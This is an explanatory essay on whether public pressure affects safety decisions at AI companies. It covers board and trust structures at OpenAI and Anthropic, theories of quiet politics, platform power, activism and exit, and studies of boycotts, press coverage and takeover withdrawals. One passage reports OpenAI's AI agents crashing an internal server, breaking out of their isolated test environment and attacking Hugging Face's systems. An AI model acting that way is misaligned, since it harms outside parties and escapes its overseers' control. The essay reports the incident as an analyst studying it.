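# Public pressure and safety decisions at AI companies

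## How AI developers make safety decisions and what counts as an effect of public pressure

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, build the most capable AI models. They all have to make safety decisions, which are choices about releasing, delaying, restricting or testing a model, or about who has the power to make such choices. People outside the company often want to influence these decisions, as do employees who have failed to change them internally. Public pressure is an attempt by either group to change a decision by making it widely known and damaging to the company, whether through viral posts, open letters, user protests or a press campaign.

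There is a reasonable case that public pressure works, since AI companies depend on scarce researchers, outside funding and customers who can quickly switch to a rival. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. But one can also reasonably argue that public pressure doesn't work, because very few people have the formal power to stop a model. Some of them have made sure that outsiders cannot outvote them, and all of them watch their competitors at least as closely as they watch the press.

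A bolder claim is that public spectacle systematically favours fast development and the people already in charge, at the expense of caution. Crowds rally to a famous founder and customers complain loudly about losing a product, while the benefits of another month of testing are hard to show the public. One can as easily argue that spectacle favours caution, since a frightening accident makes people more willing to listen to cautious staff and gives a chief executive who already wanted to delay an excuse that investors will accept.

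### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given danger level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each major launch and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without consulting the group.

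The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, sits above him. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which accompanied OpenAI's restructuring in October of that year, sets out the committee's powers. The committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation alone appoints those directors, and it can remove them. It must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or to any material weakening of its special shareholder rights.

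These powers are strong on paper, but their strength in practice is harder to judge. The memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, but, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out, OpenAI has never explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether every release needs the committee's consent or whether the committee has to notice a problem and step in. The campaign also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions include the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom the Foundation appointed to its board and to the committee in September 2026,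 and who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

### Who can stop a model at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, and it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for that sale, describes how power is divided between a trust and the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

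Public shareholders together hold 49.9% of the votes, so they would lose a contested vote even if they all voted the same way. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' voting share lapses if the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

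In October 2026, the Trust had one empty seat and four members: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it looks like a good governance body but not much like an AI safety body. He also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, though he expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

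It remains unclear who decides on a particular model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model was approaching a danger threshold. The Trust can act more slowly, by replacing directors, who can in turn replace the chief executive. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported.

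Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and xAI is part of SpaceX, so a parent company with other businesses to protect has final authority over whether to hold back a model. Pressure on either lab has to influence the parent's management, and many of the parent's shareholders and customers may care very little about AI safety.

### How pressure reaches the people who decide

The decision-makers described so far do not have to answer open letters, but they need the cooperation of staff, investors, customers and governments, and public pressure reaches them through these groups.

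Staff, investors and customers can all put pressure on a company through an exit threat, a credible threat to leave and take their labour, money or business with them. This pressure does not depend on votes. The founders' share at Anthropic can outvote every other shareholder, but it cannot make a researcher stay or a fund buy stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted before the sale that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount, which would put pressure on the company without a vote. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that generally have no votes, so any influence they have must come from the business they do with the company.

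Governments can give orders, bargain, as California's attorney general did, or pass laws that turn a voluntary practice into a duty. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second set of safety rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new law in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain considers it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI can face penalties under state law if it breaches the newer document. Campaigners who don't want to wait for a legislature try to change a company's conduct directly, which is known as private politics, and they need at least one of the other groups to do it.

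Public attention is how many people are looking at a company or an issue, while public opinion is what they think of it. A majority could favour slower AI development for years while hardly anyone raised the matter, and an attention shock (a sudden, large rise in attention, usually lasting days or weeks) can pass without changing anyone's mind. The shock may still change a company's decision, because a complaint is riskier to ignore when it reaches a million people than when it reaches a hundred, even if the same proportion agrees with it. Conversely, a lopsided poll puts no pressure on a company if nobody acts on the opinion it records.

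### Judging a case

If a company delays a model after a public outcry, the timing is weak evidence that the outcry caused the delay. Six questions help judge whether it did.

- What had the company already decided before the attention arrived? A delay that managers agreed in March owes nothing to a headline in April.
- What changed afterwards, measured against that earlier plan?
- How soon did it change? A reversal within days is easier to connect with an outcry than one a year later, when much else has happened.
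- Did the change last once people had stopped looking?
- Who gained from it?
- What else could explain it? An accident, a test result, a rival's release or a new law might have done the same work in silence.

OpenAI's safety changes in August 2026 are harder to attribute to public pressure because they followed an incident in its own testing. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, OpenAI staff linked suspicious behaviour by the company's AI agents to an internal test on 27 June but advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents then broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*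 (2026) reported that OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems and a new version of its framework on 18 August. By then it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

The timing suggests that publicity made OpenAI more cautious. The company had carried on through two warnings that the public knew nothing about, and it stopped within a month of a scandal. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two other reasons for the pause, the incident itself and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The effects of the incident and the publicity are hard to separate because OpenAI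 learned that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. The pause was also short, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Publicity may have helped bring about the pause, but the incident and the finding about Astra could have produced it without publicity.

A safety decision driven by competition can be mistaken for an effect of public pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to say publicly that it was doing so, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided safety experts. If OpenAI uses that clause during an unrelated public outcry, the outcry will look like the reason it relaxed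 its safeguards.

The kind of change also matters. Statements, interviews and promises are the easiest changes for a company to make. Written rules are a stronger commitment because outsiders can hold the company to them, but the company can also rewrite them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next danger level. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and three successive versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. By contrast, OpenAI had by September 2026 left its framework unrevised for 17 months, despite a promise to review it at least once a year, and so had to improvise safeguards for Astra.

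A company's conduct is the most important outcome, but it can be hard to establish. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute. Even a plain announcement needs careful reading. Anthropic's November pause applies to general release, so the company could still continue training and release models to selected customers.

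The "those already in charge" who gain from public pressure could be incumbent managers, who run a company, or incumbent companies, which already lead the industry. Their interests can diverge. For example, a scandal might force out a chief executive but lead to expensive rules that keep new competitors out. Keeping a position through a scandal is also different from gaining by it. Anthropic's founders would keep their 50.1% through almost any bad press because they arranged it beforehand, so if they were still in control afterwards, that wouldn't show that the bad press had helped them.

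### The decisions nobody hears about

Fortune (2025) reported in November that Kolter had declined to say whether his committee had ever halted or altered a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for information had delayed a model in practice. He added that nobody had pushed back. Without the trial, the public would probably still not know about these delays, and the reasons for them remain undisclosed.

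Research on public pressure has a selection problem because researchers and journalists study the famous episodes, and quiet decisions leave no public record to compare them with. For example, a hypothetical company might have twenty internal disputes over releasing a model. It settles sixteen in private, and twelve of those end in delay. The other four become public, and one of those ends in delay. Someone who studied only the public disputes would find that only one in four ended in delay, although thirteen of the twenty did. Even data on all twenty would not prove that publicity makes delay less likely, because employees may go public mainly when management has already overruled them.

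The bias can also hide cases where pressure worked. If a manager drops a risky launch because she expects bad headlines, the prospect of public pressure has changed her decision, but there will be no outcry, reversal or press release to show when this happened.

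## Theories of how public attention reaches a board

The main theories of public pressure come from studies of takeover law, oil companies and railways, so they need some adapting to apply to an AI company. They also conflict on the basic effect of public attention. Under one theory, managers lose power when the public starts watching, while under another, a popular company is safest when its users are watching closely.

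### Quiet politics: managers win when few people care

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, compared the rules on hostile takeovers (purchases of a company against its managers' wishes) in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In all four countries the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against strong political opposition. *Quiet politics* (2011), Understanding Society's review of the book, attributes this to the rules' low salience, meaning that the average voter cares little about them compared with other political issues. Legislators and journalists therefore defer to managers' expertise, and managers often sit on the committees that write the rules. In 1997, for example, a Dutch committee chaired by a former chief executive and with no union members drew up forty recommendations for a voluntary code of corporate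 governance, which Dutch companies essentially ignored. Culpepper regards this as a success for the managers because their defences against takeovers survived.

These advantages shrink once voters care, as they did about accounting firms' conflicts of interest after the energy company Enron collapsed. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of the same book, Culpepper (2010) sums up the finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

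If this holds for AI, attention should hurt incumbent managers, and also incumbent companies where they have been writing their own rules. A safety framework that a company drafts, interprets and amends by itself has a lot in common with the Dutch code. Attention would slow development only if voters want more caution than managers do, and would speed it up if they want less. Because the theory is about laws, public pressure has to work through a government that might act, and that usually takes longer than a week of bad press.

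A decade later, Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, qualified the argument because companies had learned to campaign in public. When Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax, business associations described it as a killer of small and medium-sized firms. The press repeated this description, which helped turn opinion against the tax. Swiss businesses still lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, even though they were united. Public attention seems to remove the advantage managers have when few people are watching, without determining who wins. Managers also act as a single group less often than they did. Culpepper (2025), in *Business power in contemporary democracies*, considers organised business a waning force and large individual corporations central to politics.

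### Platform power: users defend a service they depend on

Some companies can resist regulation even when the public is paying attention. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber have "platform power" because large numbers of people depend on them for everyday access to goods, services or information, and politicians fear being blamed for taking that away. Users don't have to organise, because politicians who expect them to object may drop a proposed rule before anyone has complained. If a dispute does start, the company may welcome the publicity. Uber, for example, often added a tab to its app so that passengers could register their disapproval with the city government by pressing a button.

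The alliance between a company and its users breaks down when users discover that their interests conflict with the company's, or when something prompts them to think as citizens. In the United States, Uber presented itself as defending passengers against taxi monopolies. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions focused the debate on tax evasion by Uber drivers and its effect on funding for the welfare state. The largest union paid for comic videos about a "Poul Uberman", which drew over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the argument.

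Attention should therefore protect an incumbent AI company when people are mainly thinking about a chatbot they use, and hurt it when they are thinking about their jobs or a cyberattack. Users will resist restrictions that make the product worse, but defending the service they have doesn't mean they want the next model sooner. Some user protests have opposed the replacement of an old model with a new one. The theory also assumes that users depend on the company. Culpepper and Thelen treat market power as necessary for platform power, and a customer who can move to a rival chatbot in an afternoon has little reason to defend the first one.

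### Private politics: campaigners choose exposed targets

In private politics, campaigners often threaten a company's revenue. Baron (2003) says in *Going Head to Head* that they look for a simple issue with moral force and a company whose customers can easily switch brands. Shell met both conditions in 1995, when it planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, at sea. Fourteen Greenpeace activists, accompanied by nine journalists, occupied the buoy on 30 April, and by June German motorists were boycotting Shell's petrol stations. Baron puts the fall in sales at 20 to 30 per cent, while Times Higher Education put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Shell abandoned the plan in June. The Independent's *Shell ‘wimps’ apologise to Major* reported that this infuriated the British prime minister, John Major, who attacked the board for giving in to the boycott, Greenpeace and the German chancellor.

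Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turn this kind of contest into a model. The campaigner makes a demand, promises a reward if the company accepts it and threatens harm if the company refuses. The company concedes when

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

Here π(x_D) is the company's profit if it meets the demand, r is the reward, π(x_0) is its profit if it carries on as before, and h is the harm. Suppose a company earns $100 million now, would earn $90 million after meeting the demand, and is offered no reward. If it faces $15 million of harm, it should meet the demand, because $90 million is more than $85 million. If it faces only $5 million of harm, it should refuse, because it would still earn $95 million.

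Campaigners don't know for certain which companies will give in. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the more likely a company is to give in, the more they demand of it and the more harm they threaten. They also demand more of a company whose practices are already better. BP had this problem after it promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 10 per cent and built a green brand. Greenpeace then used the brand to press BP over oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge, and BP eventually left the group that was lobbying to open the refuge.

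An AI company that talks constantly about safety should expect campaigners to target it, while they may leave alone a competitor with a reputation for ignoring them. Baron (2016), in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, concludes that some firms are too hard to threaten and that many others improve their practices in advance to avoid a campaign. A campaign for caution could therefore slow the most responsive lab while the least responsive one carries on and takes its customers. Whether incumbent companies gain depends on which are easiest to hurt. In the model, incumbent managers keep their jobs and give up only the policy.

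In the model, public pressure can push a company away from caution as well as towards it, because users who are angry about a restriction can harm the company as effectively as campaigners who are angry about a release. Pressure from the loudest group may also lead companies to make concessions to a different group. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, ran an online experiment in which people played two companies and two campaign groups, one confrontational and one cooperative, in a dispute about internet privacy. The more harm the confrontational group threatened, the more the companies offered the cooperative group, whose endorsement shielded them from attack.

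### Exit and voice: the power of being able to leave

Staff can also harm a company by leaving it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining from within "voice". Voice depends on the possibility of exit, but, as Lowenstein (2025) explains, Hirschman also saw that easy exit weakens voice. Poor service on Nigeria's railways led to no public demand for reform because the most dissatisfied freight customers had already moved to private truckers and no longer complained to the railways.

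An AI lab can lose its critics in the same way. When cautious researchers resign one at a time, each departure does the company little harm and leaves fewer people to object to the next launch. They have much more power if they threaten to leave together. Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats exit as a damaging step that leaders can prevent by choosing a different policy. Speaking up has drawbacks too, but it gives members a share of what everyone gains by avoiding an exit.

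The effect on speed depends on which employees the company cannot replace and what they want. Incumbent managers gain if staff would leave with them, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in their November 2023 letter, and lose if staff would rather leave than work for them. A mass exit is dangerous for an incumbent company whatever the cause, because the people who leave are likely to join or start a competitor.

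### Ten employees and a letter

A joint threat needs someone to act first. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. Someone who would sign a letter alone has a threshold of 0, and someone who would sign only after four others has a threshold of 4.

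Suppose ten employees at a lab are deciding whether to sign a letter, and each has a threshold, which is the number of signatures they need to see before adding their own. One employee has a threshold of 0, the next has 1, and so on up to 9. If everyone can see how many people have signed, the employee with threshold 0 signs first, then the employee with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have signed. If the count were hidden and everyone assumed that nobody else had signed, only the employee with threshold 0 would sign.

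If the second employee is slightly more nervous, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first employee signs, nobody is willing to be second, and the letter fails. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. If the most reluctant employee's threshold had risen from 9 to 10 instead, the average would have risen by the same amount, but nine people would have signed.

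Two almost identical workforces can therefore produce very different letters, one signed by everyone and the other by a single employee. The unanimous letter is poor evidence of strong feeling, since only one of the ten would have signed it alone. An outsider might also be able to revive a failed letter. If a rival offers jobs to people who leave, signing becomes less risky, and if that lowers just one employee's threshold from 2 to 1, all the others will sign too.

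### When a board should give in

The board then has to decide what to do about the letter. A simple rule is to reverse the decision if

probability of mass departure × loss from mass departure > value of keeping the decision

Suppose that losing the team would cost $100 million and that the board values its decision at $20 million. The board should reverse the decision if the chance of a mass departure is above 20%. If one signature suggests a 5% chance, the expected loss is $5 million and the board should keep its decision. If ten signatures suggest a 50% chance, the expected loss is $50 million and it should reverse. One employee's nervousness has determined what the board does, although the decision is as good or bad as it was before. The rule is essentially Baron and Diermeier's condition without the reward and with uncertain harm.

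A real board would have to refine it. Reversing the decision may drive out other people, so the board would have to estimate how much more likely a mass departure becomes if it holds firm. Giving in once may also invite the next threat. The value of a decision need not be financial. A board bound to a mission, as OpenAI's is on safety questions, could rationally accept losing most of the company's staff if it thought the alternative was worse for everyone else.

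### The issue-attention cycle: interest fades before the work is done

A board may also be able to wait for public attention to fade. The economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage cycle of public interest in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 article on environmental politics. A problem exists for some time before the public notices it. Then people become alarmed and feel confident that somebody can fix it quickly. They discover how much a solution would cost, their interest declines, and finally another problem takes its place.

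The cycle suggests that companies will make easy concessions early and that harder ones will stall. A lab can announce a safety review within a week, but building secure test facilities takes months, and by then few people may be checking. Delay therefore benefits incumbent managers and companies, and development returns to the speed they had planned. Pressure for speed should fade too, since customers who are furious about a postponed launch may have forgotten it a few months later.

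Some reforms outlast the attention. Downs thought that the agencies and programmes governments set up at the peak of attention usually survive after it fades. Having a reform ready also helps. The European Parliament was already well advanced with a privacy law in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that US intelligence agencies were gathering data through large technology companies. Culpepper and Thelen report that public outrage contributed to a much stronger version of the law. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, California took a privacy law from draft to passage in one week. Culpepper and Thelen still think that consumers have "short memories", and they expect courts and competition authorities to provide the more durable check.

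### Observations that would separate the theories

The theories of quiet politics and platform power contradict each other most sharply. One could test them by comparing two similar-sized surges of public attention at the same popular AI company, one over the withdrawal of a product and the other over a dangerous accident. If attention weakens managers, as quiet politics holds, the company should lose ground both times. If users protect the company, as platform power holds, it should gain from the first surge and lose from the second. Uber fared differently in the United States and Denmark, which fits the idea that framing matters, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

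Baron and Hirschman both expect a credible threat to influence a company, but they disagree about how much publicity matters. One test would compare a famous protest by people who cannot leave with an obscure threat by a team the company cannot replace. If boards yield only to the team, exit explains more than attention does. Similarly, if a board holds firm on Friday and gives in on Monday after a rival offers all the staff jobs, and press coverage has not increased, the job offer is the more likely cause.

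Testing Downs's argument would take longer, because someone would have to check a year after a concession whether the company had done the expensive parts. If companies usually had, even where no law or contract required it, the issue-attention cycle would be a poor guide to how AI companies behave.

### Pressure or information?

One objection to all these comparisons is that a board may learn something new from publicity. Under the board rule, bad news about a decision lowers the value of keeping it, while pressure raises the expected loss from keeping it. Either can lead a board to reverse the decision, and the board would usually rather say that it learned something than that it gave in.

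The Brent Spar case is unusually helpful because one of the campaign's main claims was false. Greenpeace said that the buoy could contain more than 5,000 tons of oil, while Shell said it held only 100 tons of oily sludge. *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology* (Schoon, 1995) reported that Greenpeace admitted its mistake in September, after Shell had given way. Shell had never accepted the figure, and during the boycott the chairman of its German company had said that studies favoured disposal at sea. Even in September, Shell had not ruled out sinking the buoy if it could win over the public. It seems to have yielded without changing its mind about the merits. It had learned about the pressure, specifically how many German motorists were willing to buy their petrol elsewhere.

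Information is harder to separate from pressure in a staff letter, because employees often know things about a model or a manager that directors do not. But ten people who signed because others had signed provide much less information than ten who reached the same view independently. A board that wanted the staff's judgement could hold a secret ballot and ask for reasons, while one that feared departures would care more about how many people had signed and whether they had other jobs to go to.

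If directors did nothing when they were told the facts in private but acted once the same facts were public, pressure is the better explanation. But outside experts may also have confirmed the warning in the meantime, and directors may reasonably take it more seriously for that reason.

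## Studies of press and social media pressure in other industries

Economists and sociologists have measured public pressure in industries with thousands of companies, so they can compare many cases. Their main difficulty is reverse causation. Journalists and campaigners tend to pick companies that are already in trouble, and such companies often change course anyway. If a newspaper attacks ten badly run companies and six of them replace their chief executives, researchers still have to estimate how many of the six would have done so without the attacks.

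### Protests and boycotts

Between 1962 and 1990, the *New York Times* reported 342 protests against listed American companies whose daily share prices are on record. In an event study of these protests, sociologists compared each company's return with the return expected from the market's movement. They measured returns from 20 days before the protest, because news of a planned protest often gets out early, to five days after it. Over that period, the average company's shares did 1.03% worse than expected.

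That figure is probably too high. Some of the companies had announced lay-offs, changed executives or faced a lawsuit in the same weeks. Excluding those cases leaves 274 protests and an average fall of 0.40%, which is borderline statistically significant. The protesters also tended to choose large companies with weak finances, whose shares might already have been falling. To allow for this, the sociologists estimated how likely each company was to attract a protest and adjusted for it, which hardly changed their results. But they had little to base the estimate on beyond a company's size, its cash flow and recent protests against it and its industry.

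Protests over labour or consumer issues were associated with returns four to six percentage points lower, and each extra paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with a further drop of a tenth of a point. Neither the size of the crowd nor a boycott made a measurable difference. Companies that the newspaper had covered heavily in the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors had already made up their minds about them. The largest AI companies are in the news every day, so by this reasoning another demonstration outside their offices would give investors little new information.

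*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (Brayden King, 2008) examines which boycotted companies conceded between 1990 and 2005. Concessions were more common when a boycott drew heavy media attention and when the company's sales or reputation had already fallen. Publicity may do the most harm when a company is already weak. But a weak company may also have wanted a reason to drop the disputed policy, and reporters may write more about boycotts that seem to be succeeding.

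According to the Kellogg School of Management, King's data covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies. The targets' shares fell by 0.5% on average after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage, even if customers kept buying. All these boycotts had reached the national newspapers, so the data exclude the many that did not. By 2017 King was suggesting to Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research that a company might do better to "wait it out", because so many boycotts were competing for attention. Downs's attention cycle would predict the same.

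Companies can also respond to a boycott without conceding. McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts and describe how targeted companies publicise their good works in other areas, which protects their image by "diluting, rather than refuting" the complaint. For instance, an AI company criticised for releasing a model too early could announce free access for hospitals.

Some of these gestures matter more than they appear to. Among 300 large American companies between 1993 and 2009, those that had set up a board committee on social responsibility or published regular reports on the subject were more receptive to activists' later demands. Boycotts can also weaken a company's ties to politicians. Boycotted companies gave less to election campaigns, and politicians returned a larger share of these companies' contributions.

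### Newspaper criticism of company boards

The best evidence that press coverage itself changes how companies behave comes from Russia. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) studied corporate governance violations there between 1999 and 2002, when an investment fund called Hermitage was pitching stories about them to British and American newspapers. The more coverage a violation got in those newspapers, the more likely the company was to reverse it.

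By itself, that could mean that journalists preferred to cover violations that companies were about to give up anyway. Dyck and colleagues addressed this by using Hermitage's portfolio at the start of the period. Suppose two oil companies cheat their small shareholders in the same way, and Hermitage already owns shares in only one of them. The fund will lobby journalists about that company, which then gets more articles for a reason unrelated to how bad its conduct was or how willing it was to back down. Coverage still had an effect when Dyck and colleagues relied on differences of this kind.

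The method is valid only if the fund's shareholding affected the outcome solely through the press, which is doubtful because Hermitage also took companies to court. It is still much stronger than simply comparing companies with good and bad press. Dyck and colleagues think the coverage worked partly by damaging the companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing Russian regulators to act.

In the United States, *BusinessWeek* published lists of the worst company boards in 1996, 1997 and 2000. *Managers' and Investors' Responses to Media Exposure of Board Ineffectiveness* (Joe, Louis and Robinson, 2009) concluded that the exposure forced boards to take corrective action and made shareholders richer. *Business journalism forces boards to change* (Roush, 2007) reported that 34 of the 50 companies on the lists took visible steps to improve their governance.

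The count would be more informative alongside a figure for similar companies that were not on the lists. Core, Guay and Larcker (2008) raise another doubt in *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation*. *BusinessWeek* was reporting what institutional investors, such as pension funds, thought of the boards, and those investors may have been pressing for the same changes themselves.

Ward, Brown and Graffin (2009) studied a similar list, on which the Council of Institutional Investors publicly named 93 poor performers between 2000 and 2005. Institutions responded by cutting their holdings in these companies, by an amount that depended on how independent each company's board was. The study compared the named companies with 96 companies from the bottom quarter of the S&P 500 by share performance, so poor results alone are unlikely to explain the selling.

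On executive pay, years of hostile coverage achieved very little. Core and colleagues gathered more than 11,000 articles about chief executives' pay from 1994 to 2002. Journalists were fairly good at picking out executives who earned more than their company's size and performance would justify, though they also went after people who had simply cashed in several years' share options at once. Pay did not consistently fall after the criticism, and Core and colleagues found no link between critical coverage and chief executives leaving. The stories were "largely ‘fun’ reading with no impact", in a phrase from Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Excessive Executive Pay Makes Headlines, But So What?*

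Johnson, Porter and Shackell had found otherwise in 1997. Among the 186 chief executives they studied, those the press had criticised got smaller rises. Core and colleagues attributed this to mean reversion, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back towards normal. If an executive who normally earns $5 million gets $12 million one year and $6 million the next, a critical article in between will seem to have halved his pay. Once Core and colleagues accounted for the previous year's pay, the amount of bad publicity no longer predicted pay the next year.

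Criticism of executive pay in general had a clearer effect than criticism of individuals. Between 1992 and 2008, companies responded to harsher coverage by granting fewer share options, the part of pay that journalists criticised most, and by paying more in salary. Total pay stayed about the same, so counting only the options would wrongly suggest that the criticism had reduced pay.

Hermitage probably did better than the pay critics because it asked for something specific and owned shares in the companies, while readers annoyed about a chief executive's bonus had nothing they could withhold from the company.

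### Abandoned takeovers

Takeover bids are a useful test of press pressure because each has a definite date and is either completed or withdrawn. Baixiao Liu and John McConnell, in *The Role of the Media in Corporate Governance* (2013), studied 636 large bids between 1990 and 2010 whose announcement had pushed down the bidder's share price. Managers were more likely to respond to the fall by abandoning the bid if press coverage was heavy and critical. Liu and McConnell think managers feared for their reputations. Another possible explanation is that journalists write more, and more harshly, about deals that already look likely to fail.

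Small investors' complaints also predict withdrawals. James Ang, Charles Hsu and colleagues studied message-board posts about 303 attempted acquisitions that reduced the buyer's value, and found that negative posts predicted the buyer's withdrawal, especially when the posts were informative (HKUST, *Congratulations to Prof. Allen HUANG and Prof. Charles HSU for the paper*, 2021). Such boards let China's 50 million small investors express their views (HKUST, 2022). Some of them may know things that professional analysts do not, because posters include employees of the company and friends of its suppliers and customers (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020).

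*Can Social Media Inform Corporate Decisions?* (Cookson, Niessner and Schiller, 2025), the largest study of this kind, matched 6,438 American deals from 2010 to 2021 with posts on StockTwits, a social network for investors. It compared the mood of posts about the buyer in the first days after the announcement with its usual level. A fall of one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, was associated with a 0.64 percentage point higher chance that the deal would be withdrawn, or roughly 4.5% instead of the normal 3.9%.

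The posts came before the withdrawals, which could mean that managers learned from the posts or that posters were good at spotting deals that were going to fail. Cookson and colleagues have several reasons to think that managers were learning. The link between posts and withdrawals grew stronger after a company opened a Twitter account. It was weaker for deals that regulators or the target company had stopped, where the buyer's managers had less say. It also remained after they accounted for the share price reaction, news coverage and analysts' opinions. None of these checks is conclusive, since a company that starts using Twitter may be changing in other ways too, but together they make it less likely that posters were only predicting which deals would fail.

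Long posts and discussions of the company's finances or the terms of the deal predicted withdrawals, while short posts and memes did not. The link weakened after early 2021, when crowds of small investors bought shares in the video game retailer GameStop and similar enthusiasms spread across the platforms. Managers apparently learned less from the posts after that, even though more people were paying attention.

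Cookson and colleagues also tested whether the posts worked by disciplining bad managers. If so, the mood of the posts should have mattered most for deals that investors disliked and at companies with weak governance, but it mattered about as much for other deals and companies. This is some of the best evidence that publicity can change a decision by informing managers rather than frightening them. It doesn't rule out Liu and McConnell's explanation, because a manager may care about her reputation in the newspapers and still read anonymous posts mainly to learn from them.

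The University of Melbourne's *When the Crowd Governs* describes a study by Jin, Kang, Qian and Qin (2025) of Chinese companies' plans to sell new shares privately to selected investors. In this study too, detailed comments had more influence, as did widely shared ones. Popularity need not come at the expense of substance, though substantive comments can be harder to find when a crowd is excited.

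### The bank runs of March 2023

Social media can also coordinate people who want to leave. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. Most deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did.

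*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), by Anthony Cookson and a different team, deals with reverse causation by measuring how much people tweeted about each American bank before the run began. Banks that had drawn more tweets lost more of their market value in March, even after allowing for their uninsured deposits and losses on bonds. The attention did the most damage to banks with those weaknesses.

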